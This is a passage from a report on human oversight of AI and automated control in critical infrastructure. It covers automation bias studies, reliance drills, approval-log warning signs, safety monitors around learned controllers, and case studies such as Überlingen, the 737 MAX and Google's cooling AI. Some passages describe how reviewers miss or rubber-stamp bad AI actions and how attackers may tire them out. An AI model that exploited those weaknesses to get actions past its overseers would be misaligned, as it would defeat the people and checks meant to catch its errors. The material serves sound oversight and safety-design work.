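where $B_a$ is the blame for accepting bad advice and $B_r$ the blame for refusing good advice. At $q = 0.2$, which is a serious doubt, $B_a$ has to be more than four times $B_r$. In many companies it is probably smaller, because a delay appears in the morning report under the operator's name, while someone who accepted bad advice can say that the system recommended it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore asks that overriding a system carry no career cost where managers measure throughput.

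### Does a required check make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a weak check can do more harm than no check. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including those that courts and welfare offices use. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to junior staff. A utility could likewise buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected and tell its regulator that an operator approves every action.

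Green doesn't want to leave decisions to the algorithm and instead proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and give evidence that the planned human check works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Others reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four: the reviewer can change the outcome, understands the situation, has enough self-control to act on that understanding, and intends to do the job properly. Technical design, the individual and the working environment can each help or hinder oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of a larger safety system and recommends that companies evaluate it. The pilot study supports this reply, since either one pilot in eight or six in eight got the same decision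 wrong, depending on what the screen displayed.

Both sides want evidence that the check works, and they disagree only about what to do until they have it. Green would not use the algorithm in the meantime, which suits a utility that can run its pumps without AI advice. A utility can also collect this evidence more easily than a court, because an operator can see by morning whether the tank held enough water, while a judge may never learn whether a defendant should have gone free.

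### What helps

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is one of the best-supported ways to catch bad recommendations. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, describe it as effective but unpopular with users. It needn't slow the response to an emergency if the operator has prepared. In their own study, some pilots had software that pointed out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and added recommendations only once something went wrong. In the medical emergency, these pilots decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who had only recommendations, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A control-room operator could note at the start of the shift what to do if the level in the hilltop tank falls quickly, and compare any later advice with the note.

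Independent data helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate and still followed wrong instructions. In the second experiment, with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify. A better design might require the operator to type in a reading from a second gauge before the approval button works. This would leave a record to check afterwards, though a tired operator could copy the number from the request.

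In that experiment, training specifically about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Explanations do not always help reviewers catch bad recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on advice more appropriately after the software began to display its confidence or ask them questions, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The pilots wanted simpler information. Seventeen of the 32 asked what the software had taken into account, while only three asked why it had made a particular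 recommendation. A line reading "Does not consider: traffic at the airport" might have prevented more mistakes than an explanation of how the ranking worked.

AI companies favour sending reviewers fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also describes Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers out. But fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. Yan let one group set standing rules in advance, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. That group let through about 60% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40% for people who approved each action separately. Most of the group's rules told the agent to ask for approval, which the participants then gave.

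The kind of request a reviewer judges may matter more than the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. This is a reason for a utility to present a night's pump changes as one plan, with its effect on the tanks, instead of as 12 separate prompts.

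The reviewer's job also needs attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses at important points and keeping up the skills to do the work unaided. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors, counts a badly designed job as itself a failure of oversight. A regular shift without the tool would serve several of these aims and let the utility check whether it can still manage without it.

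### What a second reviewer adds

If two independent reviewers each catch 60% of errors, together they miss $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. The second factor is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses, and it equals 0.4 only if the reviewers are independent. If the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, the pair misses $0.4 \times 0.8 = 32\%$, not much better than the 40% that one reviewer misses alone.

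A second reviewer may catch as many errors as the first but few of the ones the first missed. For example, if the first reviewer catches 60% of errors, a second who catches 87% of those and 20% of the rest also catches 60% overall. This overlap doesn't require collusion, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 40% |
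| Two independent reviewers | 16% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 95% of easy errors and 25% of hard ones, in equal numbers | 28% |
| The second catches 20% of what the first missed | 32% |
| Two independent reviewers who each relax and catch only 40% | 36% |

In Anthropic's test, the automated checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053, so they did worse on the commands where a second check was needed. In Skitka's second experiment, which compared students working alone with crews of two, the extra person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots in those crews also had arithmetic to do, but second reviewers in control rooms usually have other work too.

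A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers see different things, as the captain and the dispatcher do. The superintendent and water-quality manager, who must both approve an unusual chemical dose, should also record their decisions separately before they talk, because otherwise the second to answer may just agree with the first.

### Planting errors to measure a team

Airport security measures screeners' attention to rare events with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of test for AI advice and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The proposal is untested and its medical example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that such drills improve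 real decisions.

At the water utility, a drill could work like this:

1. An engineer and an experienced operator write a set of wrong recommendations that range from obvious to subtle. One might rely on a pump that went for repair that morning.
2. The control engineer sets the gateway to reject every command that comes from a drill. The planted request is an extra one and never replaces genuine advice.
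3. The shift supervisor can suspend drills at any time, and none take place during an alarm or an emergency.
4. As soon as the operator answers, the screen identifies the request as a drill, so that nobody believes a pump has started when it hasn't.
5. The team discusses the results without naming individuals.

Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment if a mistake in live operation could be catastrophic. This clearly applies to reactor controls. They also warn that drills can make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they start refusing good advice. The utility therefore needs to count good recommendations refused as well as bad ones caught, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one.

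A few drills can't measure a team's catch rate precisely. If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50–69%. Two drills a week would provide 100 results in a year, which is enough to judge a team of eight operators but not any one of them. The drills would also make errors more common. If the tool makes 30 requests a day and one in 200 is wrong, the team sees about one real error a week, and two planted errors would triple the total. Operators who expect drills look harder, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high.

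### Signs of empty approval

Between drills, the approval log can provide warnings. Near-total acceptance is the most familiar, but it means little without an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If $A$ is the share of recommendations that the team accepts and $p$ the share that are wrong, its catch rate $d$ can't be higher than

$$d \le \frac{1-A}{p}.$$

Suppose a later audit finds that 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the team refused only three. The team caught at most three of the 20 errors, or 15%. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives a quicker test: reliance may be excessive when people accept advice more often than it is right.

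| Sign | How to check it | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every recommendation accepted | Compare refusals with the errors an audit finds | The tool really is that accurate |
| Decisions within seconds | Time a few proper checks and look for decisions that took much less | The operator had already studied the problem |
| No refusals at night | Compare with the daytime rate for the same kind of advice | Too few requests to tell |
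| Bad advice accepted as often as good | Use drill results and audits | Too few known errors |

Chance matters most when interpreting the night shift's refusal rate. If the day shift refuses 3% of recommendations, an equally careful night shift has about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing none out of 100. The chance of refusing none out of 300 is less than 1 in 9,000, so a supervisor who sees that should find out why. The cause may well be that an operator working alone at night has nobody to ask.

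Measures of activity are less useful. In the programming study, typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish people who caught a fault from those who missed it. Those who caught it spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A company that rewarded clicks and scrolling as proof of engagement would encourage the wrong behaviour.

If one operator does badly, a conversation and some practice may be enough. If most of the team misses the same planted errors, the company should change the request, the workload or the data on the screen before it blames anyone. If the catch rate stays low after that, the company should treat the tool's advice as unreviewed, even if the log shows it was approved, and stop acting on it wherever a wrong action could hurt someone.

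## Actions that must happen before anyone can approve them

Some faults cause damage before any reviewer could read a request. A short circuit on a high-voltage line can wreck equipment in under a second, so grid companies have long let devices disconnect the line without waiting for human approval. This is a pre-authorised action, meaning that someone with authority decides beforehand, over months if necessary, under what conditions the device may open the breaker.

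### Machines that already act first

| System | What it senses | What it does | What it may not do | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current and voltage on a line or transformer | Opens breakers to isolate a short circuit | Operate breakers outside its assigned zone | The grid company's protection engineers |
| Remedial action scheme | A specified event, such as the loss of two heavily loaded lines | Carries out a planned response, such as disconnecting a power station | Invent a response to some other event | The regional reliability coordinator |
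| Reactor trip system | Reactor power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow | Inserts the control rods | Raise power or restart the reactor | The NRC, through the plant's licence |
| Safety instrumented system | Pressure, level or temperature in a process plant | Closes a valve or stops a feed | Adjust production | The plant's owner, after a hazard study |

Grid companies accept that relays sometimes misoperate because leaving a short circuit connected while somebody checks would be worse. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3% (*Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025*). Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* notes that misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse.

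Remedial action schemes respond to wider problems on the grid, so more people have to approve them. Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the owner of a new scheme must submit its design to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. Before the scheme enters service, the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies. If a single faulty component triggers the scheme at the wrong time, the grid must remain stable and within its limits, unless the scheme could have only a limited impact. The grid must also still meet its performance requirements if a single component fails when the scheme is needed.

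This approval needs regular renewal. A planning coordinator evaluates each scheme at least every five years, and the owner tests most schemes at least every six. After a scheme operates, or fails to, the owner normally has 120 days to help analyse whether the conditions properly triggered it, it responded as designed, it solved the problem, and it had unintended effects.

Reactor protection systems have to meet stricter design rules. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require them to start automatically and to keep working after any single failure. If they lose power, they must fail into a safe state or another state shown to be acceptable. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in when the power is cut. According to the NRC, a failed channel may shut the reactor down by mistake but should never prevent another channel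 from shutting it down when needed.

The criteria also require protection systems to be separate from control systems, so that a control failure leaves protection intact. An AI tool that tuned a plant's turbines would be part of the control system. NRC rules also require pressurised-water reactors to have additional equipment that differs from the trip system, from sensor output to final device, in case the trip system fails.

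Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which typically have their own sensors, logic unit and valves. Engineers work out how reliable such a system must be from the hazard. Suppose a vessel would reach a dangerous pressure once in five years without protection, and the company will tolerate this once in 1,000 years. The system may then fail on at most one demand in 200. For a simple device, the average chance of failure on demand is roughly

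$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and $T$ the time between tests. With $\lambda = 0.01$ a year and annual tests, the chance is one in 200. If the company stretches the interval to four years, it rises to about one in 50, so approving the device also means approving its test schedule.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

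Acting before approval can cause a new problem if a person is giving orders at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German federal inquiry's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructed what followed.

One controller in Zurich was handling the two aircraft that collided and a third, at two workstations, while a colleague rested. Managers had tolerated controllers working alone like this for years, and a Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual conflict warning, and the controller didn't know the warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

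Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that communicates with its counterpart on the other aircraft. The two systems give their crews orders, called resolution advisories, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew has begun to descend |
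| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in the right-hand seat, who was the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

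The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. Its crew was following the controller's late order, while the Boeing's crew was following TCAS. The controller's order would probably have been enough to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level. The aircraft should also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. International procedures now require this. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. BFU also wanted aircraft to send advisories to controllers automatically, because radio reports can arrive late or not at all.

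Albright (2012), writing for pilots, notes that American rules already put TCAS first and that two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. But even a clear rule doesn't guarantee that crews will obey it. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on a near miss in which one crew first followed its TCAS advisory and then obeyed the controller instead.

### Repeated authority on the Boeing 737 MAX

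Software that acts before anyone can approve its actions also needs reliable sensor data and firm limits, and Boeing's 737 MAX lacked both. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

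The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it with the trim switches on the control column. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS could act again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

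Each activation of the software could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, with no limit on the total. Boeing had raised this figure from 0.6 degrees during development, but key FAA certification engineers did not know this when the agency certified the aircraft.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the Lion Air crash, it told airlines that crews could stop the nose-down movement by switching off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did this on 10 March 2019, but at high speed they could not move the tail enough with the manual wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

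Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Google's move from advice to control

TCAS and MCAS followed fixed rules. The best-documented case of a learned system moving from advice to direct control is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. The networks predicted the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within limits.

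Staff vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, which they said took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a version that sent its settings straight to the cooling plant every five minutes, or 288 times a day. It had eight safeguards:

1. The software estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
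2. It checks each action against limits that the data-centre staff have set, and the local control system then checks it again against its own.
3. The cloud software and the cooling plant stay in constant communication.
4. A monitor watches continuously for breaches of the safety limits.
5. A breach automatically switches the plant to a neutral state.
6. The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
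7. The older fixed rules remain available as a backup.
8. Staff can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, giving up some savings for safety. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below after nine months. The 40% figure from 2016 measured something else, so the lower 30% figure does not show that direct control saved less. Gamble and Gao did not say how often the safeguards were triggered, so the system's safety is less well documented than its savings.

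Google removed case-by-case approval of cooling changes to save effort. Cooling usually changes slowly enough for a person to decide, and direct control was defensible because the old rules could take over at any moment. The case is therefore not a precedent for utilities facing events too fast for a person to approve the response.

A similar system later ran in two buildings outside Google. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated it daily with a conventional controller for three months at each site and measured energy savings of 9% and 13%. The software had to respect 59 limits on its commands, which it could guarantee, and 24 on future sensor readings, which it could only predict. It kept a possible command only if

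$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks, $\sigma$ the spread between them, $\alpha$ a caution factor and $u$ the limit. Take a limit of 10°C and a caution factor of 2. An average prediction of 9.4°C with a spread of 0.2 gives 9.8 and passes. With a spread of 0.4 it gives 10.2, and the software rejects the command. The test fails if all the networks make the same mistake, because they then agree with each other.

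Wider adoption has been slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a need to build operators' trust. Cooling is also far easier to hand over to AI than a grid or a water network, where a wrong setting affects the public directly.

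### Conditions for acting first

The accepted systems and the two aviation cases suggest seven conditions for any controller that acts without case-by-case approval.

1. Its task is narrow enough for the company to list every command it may send.
2. Engineers have tested its limits, including the combined effect of repeated actions. MCAS had a limit for each activation but none for the total.
3. It does not depend on a single sensor, and whatever checks it has a measurement of its own.
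4. The plant has a known safe state that it can reach without the controller. For a reactor this is shutdown, but for a water district "everything off" may be dangerous.
5. Operators can override it in the conditions where they would need to. The manual wheel on the Ethiopian aircraft was an override that failed at high speed.
6. Operators learn immediately what it has done and what it may do next.
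7. Someone reviews each action afterwards, by a deadline and with the power to withdraw the permission.

Override needs the most care, because at Überlingen a crew followed a human order instead of an automatic one that would probably have prevented the collision. The later rule gives TCAS priority over the air traffic controller, but the pilot may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. A utility can similarly let its operator stop the AI controller at any time but not override a pressure cut-out to keep a pump running. The utility has to write down this order of priority before human and automatic commands conflict.

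Controllers that each meet these conditions can still interfere with one another. NERC's rule therefore requires the planning coordinator to check remedial action schemes for harmful interactions with each other and with other protection systems. Two neighbouring pumping stations that react to the same fall in pressure would need the same check.

### A pump controller with limits

Suppose one of the invented water utility's stations pumps directly into a district that has no tank. Pump 1 does most of the pumping, and pump 2 runs at 60% speed as a reserve. If pump 1 fails, pressure at the highest houses could fall to an unsafe level within a minute, and dirty groundwater could then enter the pipes through leaks. The operator in the earlier example had five minutes just to acknowledge a request, so approval could come too late.

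The utility wants a learned controller to raise pump 2's speed as soon as the pressure falls. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. A fixed pressure controller can keep this district at its minimum safe pressure, so the learned one is worth having only if it returns the district to normal pressure more smoothly. The figures below are illustrative.

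| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Two of three sensors read below 3 bar | Otherwise, the controller may not act |
| Speed | At most 90% | The drive ignores any higher command |
| Rate of change | At most 1.5 percentage points a second | The drive slows the change |
| Pressure | 5.4 bar | A separate monitor hands over to the fixed controller |
| Duration | 10 minutes | The fixed controller takes over |
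| Repetition | One run an hour | Another run needs the operator's approval |

The rate limit comes from the physics of the pipe. A sudden change in the speed of the water sends a pressure wave along the main, with a height of

$$\Delta P = \rho\, a\, \Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $a$ the speed of the wave and $\Delta v$ the change in the water's speed. If going from 60% to 90% adds 0.5 metres a second and the wave travels at 1,000 metres a second, the surge is 5 bar. On top of a normal 4 bar, that would exceed the 8 bar that this main can withstand. In a main 2 kilometres long, the wave takes four seconds to travel to the end and back. Spreading the change over 20 seconds cuts the surge to about 4/20 of its full height, or 1 bar. Thirty percentage points in 20 seconds is 1.5 points a second, which still restores the pressure within the minute.

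The duration limit reduces the damage if the controller is wrong. A burst main also lowers the pressure, and a faster pump would then send more water into the street. If the learned controller pumps 50 litres a second more than the fixed one would, a ten-minute run adds 30 cubic metres to the flood. Without the limit on repetition, it could start again immediately and add 180 cubic metres in an hour. Boeing made the same mistake with MCAS by allowing it to activate repeatedly.

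Requiring two of three sensors to agree guards against a false start. If each sensor has a 1% chance of reading too low and the errors are independent, the chance of a false start falls from 1% to about 0.03%. This benefit disappears if all three sensors sit on one small pipe that can freeze.

The utility should test the controller in stages before giving it any authority. *LC-Opt* (2025), a test environment for cooling supercomputers, recommends starting in simulation, then using "shadow mode", in which the software makes decisions on live data but only logs them, and then allowing limited, supervised control of less critical equipment. But the utility will learn little about rare events from shadow mode. If pump 1 fails twice a year, a year in shadow mode covers two failures, so the utility also needs to stop the pump deliberately at a quiet hour, with a crew on site.

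When the controller acts, the operator's screen should show the new speed, when the run ends and the earliest time another can start. The operator immediately checks for a burst, and an engineer later answers the four questions asked after a remedial action scheme operates. The override can be an ordinary switch to the fixed controller. Cassiadoro and colleagues list what control-room staff need before they will accept a tool, including the ability to take manual control when it malfunctions.

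### Why a learned model is harder to approve

An engineer can test a fixed rule such as "start below 3 bar" at 2.9 and 3.1 bar, but a learned model has no written threshold to test. The model in Luo and colleagues' buildings had 62 inputs, and testing every combination of just two values per input would take more than four billion billion tests. Most of those combinations would never occur, but nobody can say in advance which unusual ones will.

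Good average accuracy can also hide a serious fault. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often depended only on the state of the plant, not on the proposed settings. The model scored well because the old controller had rarely changed those settings, so the training data contained few examples of what happens when they change. Predicting those effects correctly is the most important requirement for a model used in control. The team caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

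Retraining makes approval harder still. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day as sensors drifted and equipment aged. NERC's rule requires fresh approval for a change to a remedial action scheme's logic unless the change only corrects an error. A scheme that relied on a model retrained daily could need a new review every day, and each review could take up to four months. A utility can avoid this by freezing the model between engineering change reviews, but the model would then go out of date.

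The other way out is to approve something simpler. Engineers can place an independent monitor between the learned controller and the pump, with its own sensor and a few fixed rules, and give it the power to hand over to the fixed controller. It has to act early enough. If the utility wants to stay below 6 bar, the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second and the handover takes three seconds, the monitor must act at

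$$6 - 0.2 \times 3 = 5.4 \text{ bar}.$$

The monitor also makes the evidence easier to collect. Suppose the utility will accept a dangerous pressure once in 200 years. To be 95% confident that the learned controller alone is that safe, the utility would need about 600 years of operation without a failure. If the controller goes wrong once a year, the monitor fails on one demand in 200, and the same fault can't disable both, the pair meets the target. The utility can check both rates in a reasonable time by counting the controller's errors and testing the monitor repeatedly.

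A monitor protects only against dangers that someone has thought of and can measure. The one here would stop an overpressure but would not detect the pump feeding a burst, so the duration limit is also necessary. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable, but found it very difficult to list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote left the software with no permitted action.

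### When waiting is the greater danger

Requiring approval can make a fast event worse. In the district without a tank, waiting for the operator would expose people to dirty water to avoid some extra flooding in the street. The rule that a supervisor must approve anything that could injure people is based on the assumption that waiting is safer, which is false in this district.

The earlier cost test makes the trade-off clearer, although it should not decide such a case alone. Suppose that one fall in pressure in ten comes from a burst, that an operator would recognise 60% of these, and that a ten-minute run during a burst costs \$20,000. Review would then save an average of $0.1 \times 0.6 \times \$20{,}000 = \$1{,}200$. If the delay carried a 20% risk of a contamination incident costing \$200,000, it would cost an average of \$40,000, so the controller should act first. Without limits on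 duration and repetition, a wrong run might cost \$1 million. Review would then save an average of \$60,000, so the controller should wait. The limits therefore justify acting first, because they reduce the cost of a wrong run.

Companies can also misapply the argument from speed to events that are stressful but not fast. Emergencies are often slow. FirstEnergy lost three lines over 36 minutes in 2003, long enough for its operators to act if their alarms had worked. A company can also cause the shortage of time itself. The controller in Zurich had less than a minute because maintenance had removed the warnings and a colleague was resting. Before a company pre-authorises an action, it should check whether an earlier alarm or a second person on shift would leave enough time for a decision and, if so, provide that first.

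Often only the first few seconds of a response need to be automatic. A relay disconnects a line before anyone can react, but an operator can decide whether to reconnect it after a suspected fault. A reactor shuts itself down, and the crew decides when to restart it. The pump controller's ten minutes likewise keep the water safe while the operator finds out whether a pump has failed or a main has burst.

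## What AI rules require, and the records that show it was done

The invented water utility has borrowed most of its checks from rules for reactors, aircraft, pipelines and grids. Rules written for AI have added little so far. As of December 2026, the main duties in the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these rules, do not yet apply to infrastructure. A New York order already binds utilities but requires them only to provide information. The rest is voluntary guidance and the terms that AI suppliers set for their customers.

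### The EU's duties on oversight and logs

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. It divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of automatically recording events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control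 for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

Infrastructure companies were due to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027.

Many tools will be exempt even then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system already in use by that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly or if a public authority uses it, in which case the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private utility could therefore install a tool in November 2027 and owe none of these duties until it significantly changed the tool's design. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model counts as such a change. The engineering change review records for each new version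 would be the best evidence either way.

### Is an advisory tool a "safety component"?

The Act classes AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it is intended as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. (AI in trains and aircraft may come under separate provisions on regulated products.) The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this as covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity. The same tool can therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. A utility need not tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract.

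The Commission's draft excludes systems from the high-risk category if they are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", which describes most advisory tools. But it does classify as high-risk some advisory systems that only detect danger or worn parts, such as an AI pressure sensor in a water network.

The Commission classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from being high-risk.

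The table applies the draft to some of the tools discussed so far, on the assumption that a designated European company uses them.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pump schedule that saves energy | No | It optimises cost |
| Next-day switching plans, like TenneT's | Probably not | They relieve congestion, and protection relays work separately |
| Detection of anomalies in grid load or stability | Yes | The draft gives it as an example |
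| Warning that a water main will burst | Unclear | It detects a failing part, but the draft excludes a similar tool for gas pipelines |
| Advice on chemical doses | Unclear | A wrong dose can hurt people without damaging the network |
| Learned controller that keeps a district's pressure safe | Probably | It acts directly to prevent harm, although a fixed controller backs it up |

The gas tool falls outside the category because independent safety systems still operate. The case for including the burst warning is stronger because a water main has no separate device to stop it bursting.

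The chemical-dose tool shows a difference between the draft guidelines and the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component either because it has a safety purpose or because its failure may endanger health, safety or property. Bad dosing advice could meet the second test. But for critical infrastructure, the draft guidelines list six safety functions and tie nearly all of them to the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which an overdose of chlorine may leave intact. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. Until it does, a utility that doses drinking water on AI advice would be wise to assume that the duties apply.

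Suppliers can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a tool into modules. The Commission treats modules, including groups of AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision in a high-risk use. Adding a burst alarm to an efficiency tool could therefore make the whole package high-risk, unless the alarm is genuinely separable. A utility that starts relying on an efficiency tool as a safety alarm may have changed the tool's intended purpose, and Article 25 can then give the utility the provider's duties.

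A narrow category is reasonable because the Act targets failures that could endanger life on a large scale, and applying its full duties to every demand forecast would cost a lot and prevent little. But leaving out advisory tools is safe only where something else stops bad advice, such as a relay or an alert operator, and the experiments on reviewers give reason not to count on the operator. The category may also shrink, since Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists provisions that narrow the term "safety component" from 2 August 2028. These include a new Article 6(1a), which is placed next to the rule on regulated products, so they may matter less to a water utility than to a train builder.

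### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe all their uses of AI in writing within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year and must state the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

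The order covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A pump scheduler outside the EU's category therefore belongs in a New York inventory. However, the reported terms do not require anyone to approve the scheduler's advice. A utility whose tool acts without review could meet its duty to report by saying so, although the commission might then ask why.

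An inventory is still useful, because a utility may not know about all its AI. A supplier can add a machine-learning forecast to control-room software in a routine update, and the operators may see only a new column on the screen. If a utility has already listed the physical actions its tools' advice could lead to, it has much of the information the inventory needs. It could add the approval class and approving role for each tool, so that the regulator can see which model produces the advice and who checks it.

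### Voluntary guidance

The principles that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven other agencies in December 2025 are voluntary, but they cover operational technology more directly than either law. They include advice on failsafes and network design, and three other points affect what a company should record.

For passive AI systems, which only advise, they suggest handling recommendations through the company's existing change management process. At the water utility, this would suit only recommendations that already need a full engineering change review.

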